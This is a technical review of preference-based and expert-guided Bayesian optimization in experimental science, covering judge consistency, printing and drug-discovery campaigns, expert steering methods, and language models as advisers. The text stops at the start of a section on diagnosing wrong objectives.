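Experts in the same field can want opposite things. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (2012) fitted a separate model to each chemist's choices among molecular fragments. Seven chemists decided largely by the arrangement of rings in a fragment, and two had clearly contrasting tastes in rings. The three extruder operators in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* had the same protein mixture and instructions but ended up at three different settings. One strongly favoured a high water content, one preferred a balance of water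 and temperature, and one found two distinct settings acceptable.

A model that pools judgements from scientists who disagree treats their disagreement as noise and may settle on a compromise that none of them likes. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, measured how much of the apparent noise comes from differences between people. They showed chemists at Novartis pairs of molecules, some of them repeated, in two preliminary rounds. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the chemists' agreement with their own earlier answers was about 0.6, but their agreement with each other was only 0.40 and 0.32.

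A team should use one judge per campaign, ideally the person whose preference matters in the end, unless it wants a compromise between judges. If the product has to please many people, the team can use a panel, but it should record who gave each answer so that it can fit separate models later.

The judge in the printing campaigns of Deneault and colleagues was a member of the research team. This is convenient and does little harm when the aim is to test whether an algorithm can learn a stated target. It becomes a problem when the judge's answers are the evidence that the method worked, because a team member knows which result the team hopes for.

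### What the judge sees, and how they answer

The judge in the printing campaigns saw one picture of three objects, numbered 0 to 2. Each pair of cones was photographed only once, although the camera could have taken several photographs from different angles. A search that relies on one view can favour parts that look good only from that side, a loophole like those in written objectives. The team removed one distraction by printing the base under every pair of cones with identical settings. The extruder operators could handle their samples and were instructed to judge overall quality from characteristics such as fibre length, toughness and the force needed to tear the material.

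People are poor at absolute judgements such as marks out of ten, and the first few samples tend to set the standard for the rest. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six answer formats in an online study where 360 people judged text summaries or colour adjustments to photographs. They recommend ranking several options at once on a scale that also shows how far apart the options are. The models described in the previous section use only the order, so a laboratory that collects distances needs software that can use them. An operator may also need minutes to assess one warm extrudate, whereas online participants can look at several photographs in seconds.

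The *Supplement to "Preferential Bayesian Optimization Improves the Efficiency of Printing Objects"* explains that Deneault and colleagues chose triplets partly because ranking more than three options is tiring and can lead to inconsistent orders when the options are hard to tell apart. Their simulated judge had the same noise level however many options it ranked, so the simulation could not measure these effects. Pairs make more sense than triplets when each assessment takes several minutes or when only two samples stay fresh long enough to compare.

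The judge also needs to be able to answer "the same" or "I don't know" instead of choosing a sample. "The same" means that the judge has assessed both samples and finds them equally good. "I don't know" means that the judge has no opinion, perhaps because one sample is smoother and the other has the better shape. Of the nine optimization methods that Ou and colleagues list, only one can use "the same" and none can use "I don't know". A team can still offer "I don't know" and leave those answers out of the fit. That wastes a question, but recording the answer as a tie would add false evidence that the two utilities are close.

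### The printing campaigns

In the simulations that Deneault and colleagues ran before printing anything, most of the eight acquisition functions performed about equally well. Each result was an average over 100 campaigns, with a simulated judge whose noise was 5% of the utility's range. Random selection and measuring improvement from a randomly drawn earlier design did consistently worse. The team chose among the rest on practical and theoretical grounds. The article describes the chosen method as combining two new designs with the model's current best estimate in each triplet, but the supplement describes it as selecting all three jointly, so anyone repeating the study should check the archived code.

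The first test used a syringe printer that drew flat outlines of vases in latex caulk on a glass plate. Six settings, including the widths of the rim and base, controlled the shape. These settings didn't affect print quality, so the test was mainly a trial of the whole system, from printer to phone. The team ran three campaigns for a slender vase and three for a bulbous one. Each campaign had 79 experiments, with three vases per experiment. The team started the bulbous campaigns from slender designs to make them harder.

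The second test was closer to a real printing problem. A 3D printer running at 300 millimetres per second made pairs of plastic cones, a shape that exposes blobs, gaps and stray strings. The algorithm controlled six settings, such as nozzle temperature and how far the printer pulled the filament back between moves. The team left out settings that would have greatly changed the printing time, because the algorithm could then have made better-looking cones by slowing the printer down. The team ran three campaigns of 100 experiments each.

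| Target | Guided campaigns | Experiments in each | Progress | Stalled campaigns | Random campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slender vase | 3 | 79 | Levelled off at about 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Bulbous vase | 3 | 79 | Levelled off at about 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair of cones | 3 | 100 | Two campaigns near the best settings within 15 | 1 | 1 |

The final vases mostly had the shape the judge wanted, whether slender or bulbous, and campaigns with the same target ended with similar designs. Deneault and colleagues suggest that the slender target took longer because a long neck needs finer adjustment of symmetry and proportion.

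Two of the nine guided campaigns stalled below the level the others reached. The team suspects the algorithm ran too many early experiments in regions the judge disliked and then had too few left to recover. That is plausible, but inconsistent answers from the judge could have had the same effect. The team could have distinguished the two explanations by repeating a few triplets.

As a physical baseline, the team ran one campaign with random designs for the slender vase and one for the cones. Both did worse than the guided campaigns, and the gap was much larger for the cones. But if guidance made no difference, the random campaign would still come last of four one time in four. Deneault and colleagues say that one random campaign may be very lucky or unlucky, and they trust their simulations more as an estimate of the benefit's size.

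### What the utility curves cannot show

The numbers of experiments in the table come from curves of utility against experiment number. To draw the curve for a campaign, the team used the utility function the model had learned by the end to score the design it would have recommended after each experiment. The last recommendation is the design that maximizes this function, so the curve must end at its highest point, even if the judge ranked every triplet at random. The curve can show when the model's recommendations stopped changing much, but not whether the final vase is any good.

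To compare campaigns, the team fitted a single utility function to the data from all of them. This is a better test because a campaign can end below the maximum, which is how the team identified the stalled ones. A laboratory that ran only one campaign could not have detected a stall this way. However, each triplet contained vases from only one campaign, so the judge never compared a vase from a stalled campaign with one from a successful campaign. The comparison between campaigns therefore relies on the model's assumption that similar designs have similar utilities.

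If the team has finished a guided campaign and a random campaign of the same length, a blind comparison of the two would provide evidence that does not depend on the model.

1. The team fixes the final design from each campaign and prints 20 fresh copies of both.
2. Someone other than the judge photographs the copies in the same way, gives them code numbers, and pairs each guided copy with a random one in shuffled positions.
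3. The judge picks the better object in each pair without knowing which campaign it came from.

If the judge had no preference, the guided design would win 15 or more of the 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time. Each comparison needs fresh copies because 20 answers about the same two photographs would test the judge's consistency but not the printer's. A second judge from outside the team could answer the same questions to show whether anyone else sees the improvement.

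This test would establish that one final design beats another. To show that guided campaigns generally beat random ones, the team would need more campaigns of both kinds. With three of each, there is a 5% chance that all three guided campaigns would beat all three random ones by luck alone.

After the campaign in the extruder study, each of the three operators was free to look for a better setting than the algorithm's by any means, and made between one and four attempts. All three still considered the algorithm's result the best. This test was limited, though, because the operators knew which sample was which and made only a few attempts at the end of a long session.

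### How many questions, and when to stop

Theory offers little help with planning, because regret bounds such as that of Kayal and colleagues describe how fast regret grows and don't give the number of questions a particular laboratory will need. Deneault and colleagues report that their system, which controlled six settings, produced the desired object within 12 to 40 experiments. The extruder campaigns had three settings and 30 samples each, and the first 15 samples followed a fixed plan. A team with a similar problem might plan for 40 to 50 questions, given that one slender campaign had not recovered after 79.

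The judge's availability may limit a campaign more than the number of questions does. A pair of cones took 222 seconds to print on average, so each experiment occupied the printer for about 11 minutes, and 100 experiments needed more than 18 hours of printing, excluding the bases and photographs. Ranking three pictures takes very little time, but someone has to be available to do it every 11 minutes. Deneault and colleagues mention that a campaign could extend over 40 hours.

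They suggest rehearsing in software first. In their preliminary work, the algorithm placed eyes, eyebrows, a nose and a mouth on a blank face, and a judge ranked three faces at a time by how natural they looked. Forty experiments were usually enough and took a few minutes. A rehearsal can also show whether the judge has a clear target and whether the settings can produce it. For example, a judge who prefers lopsided vases can't get one if the software makes every vase symmetrical.

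Teams can stop after a fixed number of questions, as both of these studies did, or when the judge is satisfied. The screens in Ou and colleagues' study had an "I'm satisfied" button for this purpose. Stopping when the judge is satisfied is reasonable if the team needs only a good enough sample for the next stage of research, as with the extruder, but it doesn't show that the team couldn't find a better design.

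A more careful rule is to make the design the model currently predicts is best, at regular intervals, and show it to the judge. The extruder operators did this at samples 25 and 30. If the judge can't tell two successive recommendations apart, and both beat a fixed reference, asking about similar designs is unlikely to help much more. A stalled campaign could also pass this test, so when the result is important, it is worth running a second campaign from different starting designs.

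### Reusing samples

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* compares each new sample with the previous one, so each question after the first needs one new sample instead of two. On the extruder, making a sample took 5 to 10 minutes and judging it took about as long. If each step takes 7.5 minutes, a question takes 22.5 minutes with two new samples and 15 with one. An eight-hour day then fits 31 questions instead of 21.

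The operators compared each sample only with its predecessor because extrudate has to be judged warm. For the first half of the campaign, a fourth operator made 15 samples and froze them, and each judge received reheated pieces to compare in sequence. The judges then made 15 more samples at the settings the algorithm proposed. Each software iteration took about five minutes on average, roughly as long as making the next sample.

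The operators could also answer "the same". The software avoided proposing samples that the operator probably couldn't distinguish from the last one, as well as comparisons whose answer was nearly certain. Each operator said "the same" two to four times in about 29 comparisons, or 7 to 14%. In the simulations, allowing for ties began to help at about that share, while EUBO did best when judges always had a preference. No operator ran a second algorithm for comparison.

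When operators compare only neighbouring samples in a sequence, an ordinary sample may seem poor after an excellent one, and the model does not account for this carry-over. Operators also had instructions to stop any run they expected to block the machine and to record the new sample as the loser. This protects the equipment, but some of the recorded judgements are therefore predictions about samples that nobody has assessed.

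Photographs do not change over time, so a printing laboratory could reuse the photograph of any earlier object in a new comparison. One method simulated in the supplement showed two new designs next to the best one already tried, and it was among those that performed equally well. With that method, a cone campaign of 100 questions would need 201 prints instead of 300, saving about six hours of printing. However, the judge might begin to favour a picture they had seen many times, so the team would have to watch for that.

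### Answers that arrive late

When a laboratory can measure a score as well as collect an expert's judgements, it can keep running experiments while the expert is away. *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) describes two processes that run side by side. One is an ordinary Bayesian optimization loop on the measured score. The other shows an expert pairs of designs the loop has already tested and updates a model of the expert's preferences whenever an answer comes in. Before choosing each experiment, the loop loads the latest preference model and adds that model's prediction to the predicted score.

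In the tests, a simulated expert had a 10 or 25% chance of answering three comparisons at each step. On four artificial functions, fewer than 100 of these randomly timed comparisons clearly improved a Gaussian process search. But the expert always preferred the design closer to the true optimum, whose location a real scientist wouldn't know. In another test, the expert's preference conflicted with the measured score, and the answers moved the search away from the optimum. The effect was stronger when answers came more often. Late answers can therefore strongly influence the search, whether or not they are right.

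On one function, feedback made a search based on a neural network worse. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to the constant weight they gave the expert, and recommend reducing that weight as measurements accumulate. They also found that a standard method for choosing the most informative pairs did worse than choosing pairs at random. Feedback also helped in the most realistic tests, which used three drug-discovery datasets and answers from a model that Choung and colleagues had trained on chemists' choices. However, no person answered questions in any of the experiments.

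A campaign that relies only on comparisons cannot continue for long without the scientist who makes them. It can print the next batch before the scientist ranks the last one, but the algorithm then has to choose that batch using slightly outdated information.

### Models that stand in for the judge

The printing campaigns gave Deneault and colleagues enough rankings to try to predict new ones. One neural network reduced each photograph to eight numbers, and another used them to predict which of two objects the judge would prefer. For the vases, the team trained the second network on rankings from four campaigns and tested it on those from the other two. It correctly predicted 82.5% of the slender choices and 87.9% of the bulbous ones. A version for the cones reached 82%.

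Guessing would give 50%, so the networks had learned a good deal about the judge's taste. We can't tell how close they came to the best possible result without knowing how often the judge would give the same answer to a repeated pair. If that were 79% of the time and all pairs were equally hard, the best possible model would predict about 88% of the answers, and the network for bulbous vases would already have reached that limit. The average also includes many easy pairs from early in each campaign, whereas a network standing in for the judge would have to choose between very similar objects near the end. The team did not test the networks in a live campaign.

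Such a stand-in also doesn't save work the first time. Training the vase networks used two complete campaigns per target, or 158 rankings each. That effort makes sense if the laboratory will tune the same object again with new filament or another printer, which is the use Deneault and colleagues have in mind.

Learning broader preferences takes more data. Choung and colleagues collected more than 5,000 answers from 35 chemists and scored their model on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from about 0.6 with 1,000 pairs to just over 0.74 with 5,000, and was still improving. When they used the model to design new molecules, they found it helped to restrict or stop the optimization as the learned score approached its limits. A model that stands in for a chemist's judgement is itself a written objective, and where it has seen few examples, it can give high scores to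 molecules the chemist would not favour.

Biswas and colleagues let the stand-in vote during the search and have a scientist check its votes at intervals. They tested this on recorded microscope data from a thin film. The algorithm chose a location on an image of the film and retrieved the spectrum for that location, which was then compared with the best spectrum so far and two others. The stand-in voted on these comparisons by finding the earlier location whose image looked most similar and treating the new spectrum as if it were that location's. After every 15 or 30 votes, a scientist looked at the actual spectra and reversed any wrong votes.

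On average, the scientist reversed 16 to 25% of the stand-in's votes. Corrections were common at the start and jumped again when the search reached unfamiliar kinds of spectra, because the stand-in votes without using the new spectrum and can't recognise anything new in it. The search ended at locations similar to those it found when a person cast every vote.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that the stand-in reduced human voting by at least 75%. But the scientist still had to review all 150 votes from a 50-step search to find the wrong ones. The stand-in mostly reduces interruptions, from 50 to 10 or 5. People reviewing votes may also accept a plausible answer that they would not have given themselves. A team could instead have the scientist vote on a random sample of the questions before seeing the stand-in's choices. That would take less time and give a fairer estimate of the error rate,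 although mistakes outside the sample would remain.

### Checking the judge

The simplest check is to ask some questions twice without telling the judge. Repeating a question about photographs uses no extra material. The repeats should be well apart, with the objects in different positions, so that the judge is less likely to recognise them. Shuffling the positions also shows whether the judge tends to pick one side. The Novartis chemists chose the molecule on a given side between 47 and 57% of the time, and Choung and colleagues found no positional bias.

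The reversal rate is higher than the error rate because a mistake in either answer can cause a reversal. A judge who picks the better of two vases 90% of the time will give different answers to a repeated pair 18% of the time. Estimates from few repeats are also very uncertain. Four reversals in 20 repeats are compatible with a true rate between 6% and 44%.

Timing helps distinguish fatigue from a change of taste. The table gives the expected reversal rate for a pair of vases, $a$ and $b$, when a judge first picks $a$ 90% of the time. Later, a tired judge picks $a$ 75% of the time, while a judge whose taste has changed picks $b$ 90% of the time.

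| Judge | Both answers early | One early, one late | Both answers late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Tired | 18% | 30% | 38% |
| Changed taste | 18% | 82% | 18% |

A tired judge contradicts both recent and early answers, while a judge whose taste has changed contradicts only the early ones. Ten early and ten late repeats would usually reveal a change of taste as large as the one in the table. An 80% chance of detecting the fatigue in the table would take about 80 of each. Most campaigns can't fit in that many, so it is easier to limit the length of each session and track how quickly the judge answers. A run of unusually fast rankings late in the day is a reason to stop and repeat some of them in the morning.

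Rankings are also unreliable when all the samples are poor. Between experiments 12 and 19 of one slender campaign, even the judge's favourites had low utility. Deneault and colleagues explain that such dips usually occur because the judge has to rank three options that are all far from what they want. Some of the cone triplets contained objects that looked nothing like cones. An arbitrary ranking of three failures enters the model as three ordinary preferences. A "none of these" button would let the team count such triplets and exclude their rankings. Including a photograph of the best object so far in each triplet would be better still, because the judge could then say truthfully that both new objects are worse.

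If the repeats show that the judge's taste has changed, the right response depends on why. Seeing dozens of vases may have taught the judge what they want, in which case the team should keep the later answers. It can ask the judge to repeat the most influential early comparisons, then drop the old answers. It should also record when the change happened and which answers it dropped, because the campaign now has a new objective even though nobody has rewritten a formula.

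## Combining judgements with measured properties

A campaign that learns only from comparisons does not use the laboratory's instruments. In most laboratories, researchers can measure at least part of what they care about, so they can ask people a narrower question than "which sample is better?" The table lists three such questions.

| What people judge | What the instruments supply | When it suits | What a wrong judgement does |
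|---|---|---|---|
| Which set of properties is better | Each property | The team can measure the properties but can't say how to weigh them | The campaign pursues the wrong trade-off |
| Which design looks more promising | The score | The team trusts the score, and experts have hunches about where to look | The search loses time |
| Whether a sample is sound | The score | Bad samples can give good readings | The search avoids a good region or keeps a false reading |

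### Learning only the trade-off

A team developing a bracket can measure its strength and cost without knowing how much extra cost a stronger bracket is worth. The team can show the judge two sets of figures, such as 40 megapascals for €3 and 50 megapascals for €5, and ask which is better. It then fits a utility over outcomes, $u(y)$, to the answers using the pairwise likelihoods described earlier. Separate models, trained on the measurements, predict the properties $y$ of each untried design $x$.

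With this division of labour, the judge compares only two or three properties, even though a recipe may have a dozen settings. The judge's answers are about strength and cost, not printer settings, so they remain useful if the laboratory buys a different printer. The laboratory then needs new data only for the models that predict the properties.

The algorithm has to account for uncertainty in the predicted properties when it calculates utility. Suppose buyers accept any product that is at least 95% pure and reject the rest, so the utility is 1 for accepted products and 0 for rejected ones. The model predicts a purity of 97% for one recipe, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and 96% for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the algorithm uses only the predicted purities, both recipes get a utility of 1. If it averages the utility over the predicted distribution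 of purities, the first recipe gets 0.69 and the second 0.98.

*Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to virtual screening, in which software estimates how strongly each molecule in a large library would bind to a target protein. Chemists normally review the best binders by hand afterwards, because a strong binder may still be toxic or insoluble. The paper's system, CheapVS, uses a chemist's preferences to guide the search from the start.

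The team tested it on two proteins, EGFR and DRD2, using a library of 100,000 molecules for each. For EGFR, the chemist weighed binding strength against molecular weight, solubility in fat and how long the molecule lasts in the body. For DRD2, a dopamine receptor in the brain, the properties included predicted ability to enter the brain and predicted liver damage. Binding strength took the most computation, so a Gaussian process predicted it from a molecule's structure, and the search averaged over the uncertainty in that prediction.

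The system first evaluated 1,000 random molecules and then ten batches of 500, or 6% of the library in total. One chemist answered 200 comparisons per round, and all 2,200 took about ten hours, or 16 seconds each. The team measured success by counting the known drugs the search found, including candidates in late clinical trials. It found up to 16 of 37 for EGFR and up to 37 of 58 for DRD2, although the paper's conclusion gives the second figure as 36 of 57. Screening a random 6% of the library would find about two for EGFR and three or four for DRD2.

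A search for binding strength alone found at most 22% of the EGFR drugs, about half as many as the search with the chemist's preferences. The gap was larger for DRD2, where after about 1,200 molecules the preference-guided search had found more than 60% of the known drugs and the best binding-only search had found none.

These comparisons show that binding strength is a poor objective by itself, but they don't isolate the value of asking a chemist, because the preference-guided search also used three or four additional properties. Dang and colleagues had checked that known drugs differ from other molecules in these properties, so a simple written rule using the same properties might have done well too. The DRD2 result makes this more plausible, since the search found most of the drugs in its first guided batch, after only a few hundred comparisons. The team ran the EGFR search twice and the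 DRD2 search once, with one chemist, and tested no new molecules in a laboratory.

There is some evidence that fixed weights would not have captured the chemist's preferences. A linear model that counted each property separately predicted 61% of the choices correctly. Accuracy rose to 74% when the model included interactions among up to four properties, and the Gaussian process reached 80%. The 61% figure varied widely between repeats, but the trend suggests that how much this chemist valued one property depended on the others.

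The learned trade-off also depends on the quality of the measurements. The share of EGFR drugs found ranged from about 10% to 43% across different docking programs, which estimate binding strength.

This approach fails when the measured properties leave out an important quality. The chemist in the CheapVS study could see each molecule's structure, but the utility model received only the properties. If the chemist rejected a molecule because of an unstable chemical group, the model would attribute the decision to weight or solubility. A team can check for this by showing the judge pairs of samples with nearly identical measurements. If the judge repeatedly has a strong preference, the measured properties are missing something. For the printed vases, the measurements may miss the whole appearance, so it is better to compare the objects themselves.

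### Letting an expert steer the search

A battery researcher who wants an electrolyte to conduct as well as possible can measure its conductivity, and may also have a good idea of which mixtures to try. In *Looping in the Human*, Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023) designed a method called CoExBO for this situation. The expert's judgements affect which experiments the laboratory runs, but the measured property still determines which result is best.

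Before the search begins, the expert looks at random pairs of designs (100 in the team's tests) and picks the one in each pair that seems more likely to be the optimum. These answers train a preference model. In each round, the software proposes two designs. A standard upper-confidence-bound rule selects one using the measurements alone and the other using the measurements combined with the preference model. The expert chooses between them, the laboratory runs the chosen design, and the software adds the choice to the preference data.

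The software also explains both proposals with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the ingredients of a recipe. To calculate them, it reveals the ingredients one at a time, records how much the prediction changes at each step, and averages the changes over all possible orders. A researcher can then see, for instance, that a proposal's high score comes mostly from its lithium salt, and judge whether that makes chemical sense.

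### How the expert's influence fades

The combined prediction is a weighted average of the surrogate model's prediction and the preference model's. The formulas in Adachi and colleagues can be rearranged to give the weight on the preference model in round $t$:

$$w_t(x) = \frac{1}{1+\gamma t^2 + v(x)/\sigma^2(x)}$$

Here $\sigma^2(x)$ is the surrogate model's variance at design $x$, $v(x)$ is the preference model's variance converted to the units of the score, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the influence fades. The table uses the team's value, $\gamma = 0.01$.

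| Round | Preference model certain ($v=0$) | Equally uncertain ($v=\sigma^2$) | Much less certain ($v=9\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 20 | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| 50 | 4% | 4% | 3% |

The search has two protections against an expert who is wrong. First, if the expert favours a poor region, the laboratory runs an experiment there, $\sigma^2$ falls around that design, and the preference model loses most of its weight nearby. Second, the $\gamma t^2$ term reduces the expert's influence everywhere as the campaign goes on. Eventually the two proposals become almost identical, so it no longer matters which one the expert picks.

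Adachi and colleagues prove a "no-harm guarantee", meaning that the regret of the expert-guided rule approaches that of the ordinary rule as the number of rounds grows. They acknowledge that the expert-guided rule may do worse in the short term. This matters in a laboratory that can run only 20 experiments, because a confident but wrong preference model would still have a fifth of the weight in the last round. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.1 would cut the model's maximum weight to 9% by round 10, but good advice would lose weight just as quickly.

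### Tests with bad advice

The team used the four-variable Ackley function, a standard test problem with many local optima, to test how the method copes with bad advice. A simulated expert compared the true values of the two proposals after adding random error, and the team increased the variance of this error a thousandfold across the tests. In the harshest cases, the team reversed the expert's answers, so a fairly accurate expert usually chose the worse proposal.

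After 100 rounds with reversed answers, the difference between CoExBO and ordinary Bayesian optimization was within the standard error. CoExBO also withstood inaccurate choices better than a version that used the rule from πBO, an earlier method in which the expert's influence fades over time regardless of how certain the preferences are. The test therefore supports the claim that the search recovers from bad advice. It provides little evidence about how much performance suffers in earlier rounds, because by round 100 the preference model has a weight of less than 1%. A laboratory would want to see the same comparison at round 10 or 20.

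Four battery researchers then used the method to look for high conductivity in two electrolyte mixtures, one well known to them and one containing an unfamiliar solvent. Their advice sped up both searches, and they chose the better proposal more often when they could see the explanations. With explanations, the method outperformed all eight alternatives, including manual search and ordinary Bayesian optimization.

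Four people are too few to measure the effect of the explanations precisely, but their behaviour is informative. One relied heavily on the algorithm's suggestions at first. Another kept trusting their own preferences even after the surrogate model had improved. Some also expected the explanations to show how the chemistry worked, although a Shapley value only describes a model fitted to a small number of results. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, pictures and text as explanations for people tuning parameters with an algorithm, and found that explanations mattered but their format did not.

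A simpler option is to let the expert overrule the algorithm. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a loop in which the expert reviews several proposals and can choose one or reject them all and suggest another design. This is easy to set up and useful when, for example, the expert knows a mixture will clog a nozzle. But the expert's influence doesn't fade unless the team limits the number of overrides, so a stubborn expert could use up the whole experimental budget.

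### When experiments are very scarce

Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026) adapted CoExBO for laser fusion in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*. Researchers in this field fire lasers at a fuel pellet and adjust five parameters of the laser pulse to increase the energy released. A facility typically allows 5 to 10 shots a day on only a few days a year.

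Experts in such fields resist comparing large numbers of random pairs, many of which are obviously poor. The team therefore lets them mark the ranges they consider promising and draws the pairs only from those ranges, though the search can still go outside them. The team also trains the surrogate model on simulations and related experiments before the campaign, then updates it as real results arrive.

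The adapted method keeps the fading rule but replaces the upper confidence bound with expected improvement. Adachi and colleagues proved their guarantee only for the upper confidence bound, though they expect the fading to ensure convergence with other acquisition functions. With either function, a long-run guarantee offers little protection in a ten-shot campaign, where the quality of the advice and of the earlier simulations matters much more.

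### Asking people whether a sample is sound

Learning a trade-off and steering a search both rely on the instrument readings being correct. In the tar example, a glance at the flask would have been more useful than a chemist's preference for high yields, which would only have made the search more likely to stay near 100 °C.

In *More trustworthy Bayesian optimization of materials properties*, Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of check using data on perovskite films, which are light-absorbing crystalline layers. Each design was a mixture of three components, and its score was the film's total colour change during an ageing test with heat, humidity and light. These films turn from dark to yellow as they degrade, so a smaller change should mean a more stable film.

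The score could rate poorly made films highly. In one region of mixtures, the films were stable and well made. In another, they seemed almost as stable, but many were so poor that their stability readings were invalid. The team graded photographs of the fresh films from 0 (good) to 3 (poor) and fitted a model to the grades. This model was then used in place of the scientist in simulated campaigns.

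The software asked about a sample only if it met two conditions:

- The scientist had not yet judged a similar mixture, meaning one within a tenth of the full composition range.
- The predicted stability changed rapidly around that mixture.

A second Gaussian process used the answers to predict a defect score $m(x)$ for every mixture. The software converted this into a probability of good quality and multiplied the acquisition function by it:

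$$\alpha_{\text{human}}(x) = \alpha(x)\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{m(x)/\beta}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the judgements count. A mixture with $m = -2\beta$ keeps 88% of its acquisition value, while one with $m = 2\beta$ keeps 12%. Because the factor never reaches zero, the search can return to a doubtful region if it looks promising enough. The formula needs an acquisition function that can't be negative, such as expected improvement, because multiplying a negative value by a small factor makes a bad sample look better.

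The team simulated 25 campaigns of 100 rounds for each method. With human checks, the search got closer to the good region in 15 rounds than the ordinary search did in 100, and the scientist saw only about 5% of the samples. Checking every sample added very little. The best stability score was similar with and without the checks, so that score alone would not have shown which searches had ended in the wrong place.

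This result partly follows from the test's design, because the photograph grades helped to define the correct region and a model of the same grades then guided the search towards it. The grades do seem to reflect something physical, because the graders did not know each sample's composition, yet they gave low grades to the same region that was poor by a separate estimate of the crystals' stability. A live campaign would be a harder test, especially if the scientist missed defects that don't show in a photograph.

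The rule for when to ask could also miss some false readings. It prompts a question where predicted stability changes rapidly, but predictions could be quite flat in the middle of a large region of false readings. A laboratory could add a few random checks and always inspect the current best sample, since that is the result it is most likely to publish. This would take little time.

Tiihonen and colleagues let the search continue without waiting for answers, so a scientist could reply several rounds later. They also kept the low-quality samples in the stability data. Keeping them lets a team compare the two models afterwards and find regions with good readings but poor samples, which may be worth retrying with a different preparation method. But the human checks leave such regions with few measurements, so the final stability model is less reliable there.

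Teams should plan these checks before the campaign if they can. If they add one after seeing a suspicious result, they have revised the objective.

### Writing down what an expert would do

Asking people takes time, so some researchers try to capture expert judgement in advance. The networks trained on one judge's rankings did this with data from earlier campaigns. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, wrote a formula instead. They consulted staff and users at an X-ray facility whose goal is often to map how a material changes, with no property to maximise. These experts take more measurements where the readings change quickly. The formula assigns measurement $i$ the value

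$$U_i = \sum_j \lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2h_i^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the setting, $y$ is the reading and $h_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest measured neighbour. A measurement scores well if nearby settings gave very different readings. In two simulated mapping tasks, a search using this value reduced the mapping error to roughly a tenth of that from an evenly spaced grid.

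The formula needs no answers from a person during the campaign, but like other written objectives, it can reward something unintended. Random noise also makes neighbouring readings differ, so the search may concentrate on the noisiest region. Carbone and colleagues recommend a different measure of distance between readings when noise is high. A person looking at the spectra might recognise the noise without a new formula.

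### Language models as advisers

A language model can give advice at any hour and draw on published chemistry. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) presents LGBO, a method in which a language model advises the search in every round. The model receives the scientific background, the limits on each setting, the results so far and its own previous reasoning. It returns a promising point or region with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1.

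The software then raises the surrogate model's predictions in and around that region, so that the average prediction across the region goes up by $c$ times the standard deviation of that average. For example, with a confidence of $c = 0.5$, the average predicted yield would go up by 6 points if the standard deviation is 12, but by only 1.5 points if it is 3. The uncertainties stay the same, and an ordinary acquisition function chooses the next experiment. As in CoExBO, the advice therefore counts for less where the laboratory already has good data, but LGBO has no term that reduces its influence over time.

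The main tests used published data on lipid nanoparticles, 3D-printed structures, concrete and liquid chromatography. LGBO achieved better final results on all four than ordinary Bayesian optimization and LLAMBO, which uses a language model to suggest starting points and candidates. It also did well on a fifth dataset with 14 variables and against other methods that use language models. Each result in the main tests was an average over five runs.

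The team also optimised the electrolyte of an iron–chromium battery in a real laboratory. Within six rounds, LGBO reached 90% of the best value observed, while the other two methods needed more than ten. This test is more convincing than those on public datasets because no benchmark dataset existed for the task. A language model may have seen the public datasets during training, and the prompts name the materials and the goal, though they withhold the results.

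Ordinary Bayesian optimization was at a disadvantage in the main comparisons because both methods that used language models started from points the model had suggested. In a further test on the chromatography data, the team removed this difference and replaced the advice with random regions of the same size and confidence. The random advice slowed the search, which suggests that the gain came from the content of the language model's advice.

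LGBO's theoretical protection is limited because the proof bounds the harm from bad advice only when the preferred region stays fixed throughout the campaign, whereas LGBO lets the language model choose a new region every round. The paper argues that a well-informed model's suggestions will stay in similar areas. That may often be true, but it is least certain when the material behaves unexpectedly.

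The instructions to the language model make this problem worse by telling it to favor background knowledge over experimental results when the two conflict. This can stop the model from repeating the best recipe so far. But in a search for something new, the results that contradict background knowledge may be the ones that matter, and the surrogate model alone has to counteract the advice.

### Whether a language model agrees with the scientists

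The LGBO study describes the language model as an expert but reports no comparison with human experts. Its results show that the model's advice can help a search find high scores, which is the role the battery researchers had in CoExBO. Whether a language model would choose the same trade-off as a particular chemist, or the same vase as a particular judge, remains untested in the study. A model can use published chemistry to suggest which electrolyte will conduct well, but not to determine how much toxicity a project team will accept in exchange for stronger binding.

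A laboratory that wants a language model to act as the judge can test it before the campaign.

1. The scientist compares 100 pairs of realistic outcomes, including plenty of close ones.
2. The scientist answers the same pairs again on another day, in a different order.
3. The language model answers them without seeing the scientist's choices.
4. The team compares the model's agreement with the scientist to the scientist's agreement with their own earlier answers.

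As with the vase networks, the scientist's own consistency limits how closely a model can match their answers. If the scientist gives the same answer on 82 of the 100 pairs when asked again, even the best model would match at most about 90. A model that matches 82 agrees with the scientist roughly as often as the scientist does on a repeat, although with 100 pairs each measured figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The team should also look at the pairs where the model and the scientist disagree. If the model always prefers the cheaper material, for example, that bias will skew the search in every round, even if overall agreement is high.

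## Recognising that the objective is wrong: reported cases

A campaign's score can be misleading whether a person wrote it or an algorithm learned it from comparisons. A team that suspects this has to work out what is wrong before changing anything, because faults that look alike can need different repairs.

### A test for four faults

Suppose a sample's score doesn't fit what the scientists see when they look at it. They can ask four questions, in this order:

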